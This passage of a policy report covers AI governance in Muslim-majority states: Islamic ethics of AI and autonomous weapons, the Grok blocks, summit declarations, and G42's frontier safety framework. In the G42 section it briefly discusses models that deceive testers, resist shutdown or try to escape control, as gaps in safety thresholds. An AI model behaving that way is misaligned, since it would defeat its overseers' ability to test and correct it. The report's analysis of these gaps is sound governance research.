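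If Malaysia had already passed the bill in the form proposed in July, the laboratory would be a developer, because it trained the model in Malaysia. The bill should apply to the unfinished model because it would cover a system's whole life from early development, although the laboratory might object that the paper defines "AI systems" as operative systems. The model would be high-risk, because an attack on a power station could kill people. The laboratory would have to assess and document that risk, provide for human oversight and report the discovery as a near miss. The Central AI Authority could investigate and direct the laboratory to reduce the risk.

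Enforcing that direction would be difficult. The company would have no staff in the country, so the authority would probably have to act through the operator of the data centre, which may have no duties under the bill. The authority would also have very little time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and the laboratory could copy it to Abu Dhabi in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

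In Abu Dhabi, the laboratory could resume training without a comparable legal duty to assess the model or report its capabilities. The UAE's charter includes principles of safety and human oversight, but there is no penalty for ignoring them. Emirati cybercrime law would apply to an actual attack. If the laboratory used the Stargate campus, the planned American monitoring system would only check whether it was an approved user. The Emirati government and the state-linked companies that run the site could still cut off the laboratory's power or end its lease, but they would be acting on a contract or an official order because no Emirati AI law defines when a model is too dangerous to train.

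Malaysia would still formally have a claim over the model after the move, because the laboratory had developed it partly in Johor. To act on that claim, the Central AI Authority would need help from the UAE, which would have no matching law of its own. The laboratory might face a greater risk from the EU. If it put the model on the European market, the EU's AI Act would apply wherever the training took place, and the European Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

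## Religious and political values in AI policy

Governments without binding AI laws have often endorsed statements of values instead. Some of these statements are explicitly Islamic, while others are interfaith or national. They bind almost nobody, but they show what governments want AI to protect. Officials sometimes enforce similar values through older laws.

### What the declarations oblige anyone to do

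The Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World has the widest support. SDAIA, the Saudi data agency, launched it in September 2024 with ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO. All 53 ICESCO member states approved it in March 2025, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). Its seven principles cover fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, humanity, and benefit to society and the environment (ICESCO, 2025). SDAIA's ethics principles for Saudi Arabia have the same seven headings, so the member states in effect approved Saudi Arabia's principles.

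In its *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), ICESCO criticises existing AI charters for ignoring local cultures, being too abstract and not separating public from private uses of AI. It wanted a "local universal", meaning principles that come from the Islamic world but make sense to everyone. It also proposed a new principle of "truth and authenticity", which would require AI to contribute to human knowledge as well as be transparent. That principle is missing from the seven headings, which are about as abstract as the charters ICESCO criticised.

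Approving the charter commits a government to very little. The charter's recommendations cover training, digital literacy, research networks and a yearly meeting of ministers. ICESCO has also launched an Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Index, which Leaders MENA describes as one of the main initiatives resulting from the charter. A low score might embarrass a government, but ICESCO cannot fine developers or inspect data centres.

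The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists within the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), rules on new questions in Islamic law and took up AI in Doha in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes permissibility the "default ruling" for developing and using AI, subject to six conditions. AI must have a lawful purpose, bring benefit and prevent harm, protect information and rights, and be honest and transparent. It also "must not insult or abuse beliefs, religions, or religious symbols", or threaten individual, social or national security. Devout engineers may feel bound by the resolution, but the academy cannot make national courts apply it. ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) presents the academy as a supporter, though the resolution records only that the jurists had reviewed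 the charter.

Other OIC statements are political. The organisation's human-rights commission (IPHRC) issued the *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* in 2024, and the commission's director still argues that AI needs a legal framework based on human rights, Trend reported in June 2026. In May 2025 a group of OIC members adopted a declaration in Tehran that promised cooperation on AI research, infrastructure and governance. Dawn lists high-level delegations from seven of the nine states compared here, all but the UAE and Egypt. In March 2026 Iranian forces damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, both OIC members.

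The UAE's best-known commitment is to an interfaith pledge, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched it in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Signatories promise "algorethics", or ethics built into the design of algorithms. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the UAE's council for religious rulings, signed in January 2023 alongside a member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate council. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023) names the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which he leads, as a co-organiser of the signing. The forum also helped organise a later signing in Hiroshima, where leaders of other religions joined, according to Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace*. But bin Bayyah signed as a religious leader, and his signature places no duty on G42 or any other Emirati company.

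In February 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that the country's AI Governance Bill would give special attention to moral and ethical questions, whereas Western practices "tend to focus on technical and legal aspects" (The Sun Daily, *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability*, 2026). The contrast is unfair to the European Union, whose AI Act bans social scoring and harmful manipulation on moral grounds. His claim also fits poorly with the proposals his government published in July. They do not list moral harm as such, so an immoral use of AI would count as a harm mainly if it broke another Malaysian law.

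### The aims of Islamic law

The Qur'an and the reports of the Prophet's words and deeds do not mention AI, so Muslim scholars have to reason from the purposes of the rules they do contain, known as *maqasid al-sharia*, the higher aims of Islamic law. The jurist al-Ghazali set out the classical list of five around 1100: the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The ban on alcohol, for instance, protects the intellect, and the ban on theft protects property.

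Scholars apply the aims to a new technology by asking which of them it helps or endangers. A chatbot that invents religious rulings would endanger religion, and one that defrauds pensioners would endanger property. Lineage covers the family and sexual morality. Some scholars add honour, which *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) applies to fake images in Indonesia. The paper argues that policy based on these aims should stop degrading content from spreading as well as punish those responsible afterwards.

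The aims often conflict. For example, a medical system that saves lives may also expose patients' secrets. Yaqeen Institute's *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* recommends using a branch of Islamic law for weighing benefits against harms. The paper offers a method but leaves most rulings on particular uses of AI to others.

### Who is responsible when a machine kills

*Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility* (Muhammad and Rahmani, 2026) concludes that Islamic law forbids using autonomous weapons, which select targets with little or no human intervention, to attack. Muhammad teaches law in Islamabad, and Rahmani advises the International Committee of the Red Cross on Islamic law.

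Some Islamic scholars treat making a weapon and using it as separate questions, so permission to build one does not include permission to use it. The Qur'an tells Muslims to prepare whatever power they can against their enemies, and most commentators apply this to whatever weapons are modern at the time. Some scholars would therefore regard building autonomous weapons as a collective duty once other countries have them. The Egyptian-born scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi made the same distinction about weapons of mass destruction, which he thought Muslims should make but never use.

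Muhammad and Rahmani give several reasons for forbidding attacks by machines. Islamic law, like the Geneva Conventions, requires soldiers to spare people who are not fighting and to avoid disproportionate harm. They doubt that a machine could tell a wounded soldier from one pretending to be wounded. Muslim states have also joined the Geneva Conventions, and since Islam obliges believers to keep their agreements, the treaty rules become religious duties too. Finally, a lawful act of war requires an actor with legal capacity, and jihad is partly an act of worship, which a machine cannot perform.

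Saputra and Daipon (2026), in *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas*, also hold that machines lack the capacity for responsibility, but they allow more military use of AI. Responsibility in Islamic law requires reason, intention and free choice. A machine has none of these, so the sin of a wrongful killing falls on the people who designed, approved or launched it. The paper compares the machine to a trap, whose maker is liable for a death even if it comes much later, and to a trained animal, whose handler is liable for the harm it does. On this view, an army may use AI as a tool if people keep control and a court can trace responsibility to them.

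The trap analogy weakens part of Muhammad and Rahmani's case. If jurists can hold a person responsible for what a trap does, an autonomous weapon's own lack of capacity is not enough reason to forbid it. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that a commander cannot foresee or control what such a weapon will do. That claim is partly about engineering and could be true of only some weapons.

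They also make an exception for defensive use to protect civilians and military installations. Automatic interceptors around the Abu Dhabi campus would probably qualify. But a machine lacks legal capacity whether it is defending or attacking, so the exception makes most sense for systems that shoot down missiles and drones rather than people.

The five aims of Islamic law do little to settle the debate over autonomous weapons. Protecting life can justify keeping killing decisions away from machines, but it can also justify letting a machine stop a missile faster than a person could. The older rules about intention and liability settle more. The same is true in medicine. *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter from a Qatari university, considers the liability of medical teams, licensing institutions and AI developers,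 much as a secular lawyer might.

### Whether Islamic ethics adds anything

Saputra and Daipon think secular ethics leaves out responsibility before God. This responsibility could matter when fifty engineers contribute to a weapon. A court may be unable to convict any of them, but a believer among them still expects to answer to God for their own part.

Sceptics can point out that Islamic and secular ethics often reach the same conclusions. Muhammad and Rahmani reach the same verdict on autonomous weapons under the Geneva Conventions and under Islamic law. In medicine, a number of studies have looked for the four standard secular principles (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice) in Islamic sources, according to *General approaches to ethical reasoning in Islamic biomedical ethics discourse*. The more of these principles scholars find there, the harder it is to argue that Islamic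 ethics gives doctors different advice from secular ethics.

The Islamic answer to a question is also hard to identify when scholars disagree. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients*, a paper on Saudi hospitals, notes that Muslims have no supreme legal authority and that scholars have given contradictory answers to some bioethical questions. The OIC's jurists can issue a resolution, but a national council may rule differently.

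Islamic principles give different guidance from secular ones on religion and sexual morality. A secular regulator may not object to AI-generated blasphemy or consensual pornography, but both conflict with the aims of Islamic law. On weapons and medicine, Islamic principles have so far mainly added another reason for rules that many secular lawyers already support.

### Content, harm and the state

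Politicians appeal to "values" for at least three purposes: to keep offensive material out of public view, to prevent harm to people, and to protect the authority of the state. The Fiqh Academy's six conditions cover all three. A government can strictly enforce the limits that serve one purpose while neglecting those that serve another.

Limits on content and limits on harm overlap in the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026).

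Indonesia's communications ministry suspended access to Grok on 10 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) identifies the legal basis as a 2020 ministerial regulation that bars online services from containing or spreading prohibited material. The ministry called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity.

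The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices on 3 and 8 January that required technical and moderation controls. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. MCMC found that this did not address risks from the system's design, and restricted access to Grok on 11 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026). The regulator cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it a crime to send obscene, indecent or grossly offensive messages with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass.

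Both blocks were short. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, after X, the social network that offers Grok, confirmed it had added the required safeguards (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Indonesia probably restored access after that weekend, although ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that it had done so by then. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* describes the ministry as just beginning a conditional restoration at the time of publication, after X promised in writing to strengthen safeguards and restrict some features. The ministry reserved the right to block Grok again.

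The governments mostly cited harm, a reason that doesn't depend on any particular religious doctrine. The mainly Catholic Philippines also blocked Grok. But the laws the governments used go further than protecting victims, since a rule against obscene content could cover a sexual image of an invented adult, which a rule against harm would not.

Türkiye has restricted AI output to protect authority. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output after the chatbot produced insults to President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Insulting the president is a crime in Türkiye, punishable by up to four years in prison. The court could block the output without proof that it had injured anyone.

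### The human-rights criticism

Critics say that governments that promise ethical AI also monitor and punish their own citizens, often with no independent courts or press to stop them. The evidence varies considerably by country.

In Malaysia, the dispute is over Section 233, which MCMC also used against Grok. In 2021, prosecutors charged the activist Heidy Quah under the section for a 2020 Facebook post about poor conditions in immigration detention centres. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal struck out the words "offensive" and "annoy" as unconstitutional. The Federal Court, the country's highest, restored them on 6 February 2026, two weeks after the Grok restriction ended.

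In *Freedom of expression implications of the Federal Court decision in Heidy Quah* (2026), the London-based free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 calls for the repeal of the whole section. It lists the section's use against satire, organisers of LGBT events and a book editor, and argues that neither MCMC nor the police are independent. It also objects that the court's decision still allows prosecution for speech that offends religious sensitivities or attacks the monarchy's constitutional role.

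The judges defended the section as providing "a safe online environment" and protecting people from harm, according to The Star's *Federal Court restores ‘offensive’ and ‘annoy’ in CMA, says not unconstitutional* (2026). They also narrowed it. The law firm LHAG's *The Intent Test* explains that prosecutors must now show that the sender's dominant purpose was to cause distress or harm, which excludes satire, political debate and speech in the public interest. Although the court kept a broad law in place, it rebuked the government, holding that the state should never have prosecuted Quah and telling the attorney general to write guidelines.

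The narrower test also makes the section hard to apply to AI. A chatbot has no purpose of its own, as the Islamic scholars stress, and a user who makes a sexual image for private amusement may not intend to distress anyone. The regulator may need a clearer law to handle another case like Grok.

Indonesia's 2020 regulation also prohibits material that causes public anxiety or disturbs public order, which could include criticism of the government. In 2022 the ministry used the regulation to block PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam for several days because they had not registered. Indonesian courts sometimes limit the state. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that government bodies cannot be victims of criminal defamation under the country's internet law.

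Punishments for online speech in the Gulf have been more severe. In 2023, a Saudi court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with a handful of followers, to death over posts on X and YouTube. An appeal court overturned the sentence, and he then received 30 years in prison. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that he was ashamed of the case and blamed bad laws, which he said he was trying to change. In the UAE, the human-rights activist Ahmed Mansoor has been in prison since 2017, at first for social-media posts. In 2020, Qatar made it a crime to spread false news with intent to harm national interests, punishable by up to five years in prison.

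Dubai's police have used Oyoon, a surveillance network of facial-recognition cameras, since 2018. They credit it with catching wanted criminals and making the city safer, which is a reasonable defence of the cameras but not of the lack of supervision. The UAE's federal data-protection law exempts government bodies, so residents cannot use it to challenge how the police use the recordings.

The stronger argument for executive action against AI companies is speed. MCMC blocked Grok eight days after its first notice. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can impose large fines itself, but only a court can order internet providers to block a site, and it must find the order proportionate. Malaysia's process protected victims sooner, but it also let one agency investigate, judge and punish, which would be much more worrying if the target were a newspaper.

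### Common ground with AI safety

AI safety research mainly aims to keep advanced AI under human control and prevent catastrophic harm. The Islamic texts share some of these aims. ICESCO includes human control of AI and compensation for harm among the charter's principles of governance. Saputra and Daipon would not let a developer blame the machine, and they make foreseeable harm a basis for liability, which would give a laboratory a strong reason to test a model before releasing it. The Fiqh Academy has recommended studying whether AI could have legal personality, so its jurists have not yet ruled out letting a company shift liability onto its software.

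Knowing who is responsible for a model does not make it controllable. A government could agree to all of the charter's seven headings and the academy's six conditions without requiring tests for deception, resistance to shutdown or the ability to help make weapons, because none of them mentions such tests.

Limits on content can distract from dangerous capabilities. Anyone could see what was wrong with Grok's images, and MCMC could check whether the chatbot still produced them. A model that refuses to insult any religion might still help someone make a pathogen, and a regulator would find that out only by testing for it. MCMC's demand for safeguards in the system's design is a useful precedent because a regulator could demand the same for dangerous capabilities.

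Protecting state authority fits least well with AI safety. A surveillance system that does what a security service wants is under human control, but it could help a small group hold power unchecked, which many safety researchers count among the dangers of advanced AI. Laws that protect the state's reputation also discourage people from reporting failures. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes spreading false news with at least a year in prison, so an engineer at a state-backed laboratory might not leak a test result if its accuracy could be disputed. A Malaysian engineer could at least cite the Federal Court's protection for speech in the public interest.

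## What these states have signed and joined on AI safety

The nine states have signed international statements about AI much more readily than they have passed binding laws at home. Since 2023 governments have held four AI summits, formed a network of testing institutes and appointed a scientific panel at the United Nations (UN). China and the United States have each founded their own group. Most of these bodies require so little of their members that membership is better evidence of a government's foreign ties than of how it would handle a dangerous model.

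### Summit declarations

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on catastrophic risks. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Computer Weekly lists the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Türkiye among the signatories. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* does not list the other five states as participants, so they did not refuse to sign.

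The signatories promised to study the risks together and to improve their ability to test models, but faced no penalty if they did neither. One result was the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments nominated experts to its advisory panel, and the report lists Fahad Albalawi, an adviser at SDAIA, as Saudi Arabia's.

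In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further and agreed to work on defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The same four states signed, but China did not. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 had much less about catastrophic risks. The UAE, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and China signed it, and the United States and Britain declined to sign.

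India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration. The list includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Egypt, but not Qatar, Malaysia, Türkiye or Pakistan.

The New Delhi declaration is easy to endorse, and the United States, Israel and Iran all endorsed it in the same month that they went to war. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". On security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration does not mention biological weapons, loss of human control or any point at which a developer should stop.

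The 2026 text is so mild that not signing it is weak evidence of a government's views on AI. Pakistan's absence probably has more to do with India, which it fought in May 2025. The UAE and Indonesia signed at all four summits, unlike the United States, which did not sign in Paris, and China, which did not sign in Seoul. But they signed a warning about catastrophe in 2023 and a text without the word "safety" in 2026, so they have been consistent only in attending and agreeing with the host.

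The UAE is due to co-chair the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and host the 2028 summit, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which carries a report by the Emirati state news agency. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", but does not mention a co-chair. The arrangement would be normal, though, since India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

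Hosting a summit gives a government some control over the agenda. Britain focused its summit on catastrophic risk, while India focused on access to AI and economic growth. The UAE could put dangerous capabilities back on the agenda in 2028, but it would still need the United States and China to agree to any significant text.

### Testing institutes

No Muslim-majority state belongs to the main international network of government bodies that test advanced AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

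The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Its work is more practical than the summit declarations. In 2026 the members completed their first guide for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, compare results and keep records. It also covers capability elicitation, which means finding out the most a model can do. A careless tester can underestimate a model that would do far better with different instructions or tools. Members have also written about which results to withhold, because a detailed report on a biological test might help someone misuse the model.

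Kenya's membership suggests that a country can take part without frontier models or great wealth, though it does need people who can do the testing. Malaysia may be the most likely of the nine to join, but its AI Safety Institute was still under development in late November 2026, according to Xinhua. Until they join, the UAE and Malaysia will have no part in writing the network's methods for testing the models that run in the Abu Dhabi and Johor data centres.

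As chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, Malaysia also promoted a regional alternative, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which the region's leaders backed at their Kuala Lumpur summit that October. Three of ASEAN's eleven members (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brunei) have Muslim majorities. ASEAN decides by consensus and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary, so the network can pool expertise but cannot make developers submit to tests. Singapore also belongs to the international network and could share what it learns there.

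### Groups led by China and the United States

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

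Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan are among the founders of a global AI cooperation body. Pakistan sent its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, to sign, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*. Indonesia's state broadcaster, RRI, reported that country's membership in *Indonesia Joins 28 Other Nations to Launch Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026). Some of the other six states may also have signed, since Stan counts ten African and twelve Asian countries and the news reports name only a few.

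Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article's summary of the agreement mentions no inspections, required tests or limits on training. WAICO could acquire such powers later, but for now its founders have mainly agreed to discuss AI in a Shanghai-based organisation.

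Pax Silica is a US-led group focused on supply chains. Its members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs, and on protecting sensitive technology from rivals. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. Membership does not commit a government to testing models. American officials want to extend the G42 monitoring system to other members, but that system would not commit governments to testing models either.

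In the table, a dash means that the comparison lacks evidence of membership in either group.

| State | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Chinese- or US-led group |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Signed | Endorsed | Pax Silica |
| Saudi Arabia | Signed | Endorsed | — |
| Qatar | Did not attend | Not listed | Pax Silica |
| Malaysia | Did not attend | Not listed | — |
| Indonesia | Signed | Endorsed | WAICO |
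| Türkiye | Signed | Not listed | — |
| Kazakhstan | Did not attend | Endorsed | WAICO |
| Pakistan | Did not attend | Not listed | WAICO |
| Egypt | Did not attend | Endorsed | — |

The entries in the last column largely follow the UAE's and Qatar's existing ties to the United States, and Pakistan's and Indonesia's to China. None of this suggests that Muslim-majority states share a common position, or that they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

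### Three tests at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, a US-led one in March on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a China-led one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither great power blocked the other's resolution, so the nine states did not have to choose between them.

The UN General Assembly's February 2026 vote on a scientific panel was harder. The Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks in an annual report. The panel cannot tell governments what to do, and the resolution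 excludes military AI from its work.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. It objected to the panel's existence. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

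None of the nine states sided with the United States, not even the UAE and Qatar, which had joined Pax Silica a month earlier. China did not oppose the panel either. The vote totals leave out 72 of the UN's 193 members, so some of the nine may not have voted. Even if all nine voted in favour, more than a hundred other countries did too, so the vote is poor evidence that the nine coordinated. Not siding with Washington also brought no obvious penalty, since the UAE received its favourable export status five months later.

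The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a week after the vote, so it seems to object less to joint statements about AI than to giving the UN a role.

At least four of the nine have a national on the panel. The Emirati member is Tuka Alhanai, a researcher at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The Egyptian member is Mennatallah El-Assady, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* also lists experts from Pakistan and Türkiye. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, so their governments cannot formally instruct them.

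These states split most clearly over autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution expressed concern about the weapons and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it, while China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Türkiye abstained. The other six states neither opposed it nor abstained. Türkiye exports armed drones, and the two Gulf states buy them and want to make more of their own. These interests explain the three states' abstentions better than religion does.

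These votes show no sign that the nine states act together on AI. The non-binding Riyadh Charter is the closest they have come to a common text.

### What the companies promised

Companies made more specific promises than governments did. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original 16 included two from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models.

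Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would test its models for severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them.

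G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. The Technology Innovation Institute was still not among them when METR updated the list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The institute's absence is less alarming because its models are well behind the frontier, but it releases their weights and cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

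MBZUAI did not sign the commitments. Its K2 Horizon family includes the largest open-weight model from any of the nine states, apart from humain-m3, which Saudi Arabia plans to release. The Emirati commitments therefore may not cover the UAE's strongest models.

### G42's framework

G42's framework sets thresholds for two dangers, biological and cyber. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design a new weapon with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that might cause critical damage.

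G42's framework largely omits autonomy. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported that G42 would assess risks from "autonomous operations in specialised fields", and the company's launch announcement also mentioned autonomous decision-making. But G42's summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". The framework therefore sets no threshold for a model that deceives its testers, resists shutdown or can automate AI research. Google DeepMind's policy covers all of these in some form, and Microsoft's covers automated AI research.

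G42 tests its models in two stages. It first runs a model on standard tests related to each danger. If the model does worse than another company's model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below" the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is too. Otherwise it evaluates the model in detail, and staff try to draw out its full abilities with better prompts, further training and software tools. They may test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages, which is sensible because a model's safeguards can be weaker outside English.

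The shortcut saves work for a company that is behind the frontier, but it is reliable only if the standard tests measure the right thing. A model trained heavily on biology could do badly on a general test and still be good at one dangerous task.

G42 uses two scales to match its safeguards to the danger, one for misuse of a released model and one for theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters).

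| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures | No new measures, and G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful attacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to get the weights |
| 3 | Withstands sophisticated attempts | Withstands concerted attempts with state support |
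| 4 | Withstands concerted attempts with state support | Withstands concerted attempts with state support |

The top two levels of protection against theft set almost the same standard, so it is unclear what G42 would have to add to move from level 3 to level 4.

G42 must restrict a dangerous model's deployment if it cannot protect the model well enough against misuse, and must pause work on making the model more capable if it cannot protect the weights well enough against theft. G42 can therefore keep improving a model that is too dangerous to release, as long as the weights are well guarded. This rule is reasonable for biological and hacking risks, where the danger comes from outsiders who get hold of the model, but it would not work for a model that is itself trying to escape control.

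Under the framework, G42 would also wait until a model reaches one threshold before defining "a more advanced threshold" with stronger safeguards. The company would then be deciding how much danger is too much when it already had a dangerous model and a commercial reason to release it.

#### Who checks

A board of four G42 executives oversees the framework: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They review the most capable models, investigate breaches and report serious ones to the company's executive committee. The committee also approves any change to the framework, and no outsider has a vote in these decisions.

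G42's framework calls for an annual external review of whether the framework is adequate. In its launch announcement, G42 went further and promised external reviews "to ensure compliance". A reviewer could find the framework adequate without checking whether G42 followed it. According to Fast Company Middle East, METR and the French non-profit SaferAI advised on the drafting, which is different from auditing a model.

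#### Whether G42 has used it

G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases, the last of which should have begun around February 2026. The best evidence that G42 uses it is the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public ranking that its subsidiary Inception built to measure how risky models are in cyber security, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard shows that G42 has tests, but not that a result has ever changed a decision about a model.

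G42 shows little sign of having revised its framework. METR's December 2025 edition included other companies' updated policies, but G42's entry still listed only the two original dangers. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, but its summary page has none. The page offers the framework for download and still describes the phases as plans.

It is also unclear which models count as G42's. The testing rules apply to "our models" and to "a given G42 model". G42 released K2 Think V2 jointly with MBZUAI and Cerebras, and a G42 company helped to make Jais 3. A strict reader could argue that both are MBZUAI's models, so the rules don't require G42 to test them. G42 could settle this by publishing a list of the models the rules cover.

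### Models that other companies train in G42's buildings

G42's framework does not cover a model that OpenAI trains in Abu Dhabi, even if the model runs in a building that G42's subsidiary Khazna built or on chips that G42 owns. The theft protections have the same limit because they increase with the measured capabilities of G42's models. G42 could therefore have strict rules for guarding a modest Arabic model and no published rule of its own for guarding a far more capable American model on the same campus.

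This is partly reasonable. OpenAI would not want its landlord to inspect unreleased models, and every extra person with access makes theft easier. OpenAI has its own policy, which covers more dangers than G42's. Under the version METR quotes, if a model has "critical" capabilities, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision about release.

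The tenant therefore makes the decisions about the most dangerous models on the campus. If OpenAI found that a model in Abu Dhabi could help a beginner make a biological weapon, G42's framework would not require anyone to tell G42, G42's board would have no role in the response, and Emirati law would not require a report. California officials might learn of it first, because the state's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

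Securing the model weights depends on both companies. OpenAI's policy requires strong controls for its most capable models, but Khazna's staff may control physical access, power and cooling. Some developers' policies address this explicitly. Anthropic's, for example, as quoted by METR, requires the company to document how its models will meet its security standard even in a partner's facilities. G42's framework does not promise to meet a tenant's standard, so OpenAI has to get that commitment by contract, and the public cannot check the terms.

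A tenant without a safety policy would be a bigger problem. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments were not on METR's list in December 2025, and many developers never signed. If the United States approved such a company to use the campus, no published safety framework, its own or G42's, would cover a model it trained there. G42 could prevent this by requiring every tenant that trains large models to have a framework and confirm that it has carried out the tests. This requirement would not give G42 access to the models.

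## Whether hosting AI computing gives a state influence over safety rules

A host government could make a safety framework a legal condition for training large models on its territory, but neither the UAE nor Malaysia has done so. Whether a foreign laboratory would comply or leave depends on how much the laboratory and the United States need the host state's land and electricity.

### Four views of host states

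Researchers who want international limits on AI training tend to see host states as necessary partners. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, chips can be counted and withheld, and very few companies make them. Inspectors would therefore check compliance with an agreement at data centres, and only the host state can authorise inspections and enforce them if an operator refuses.

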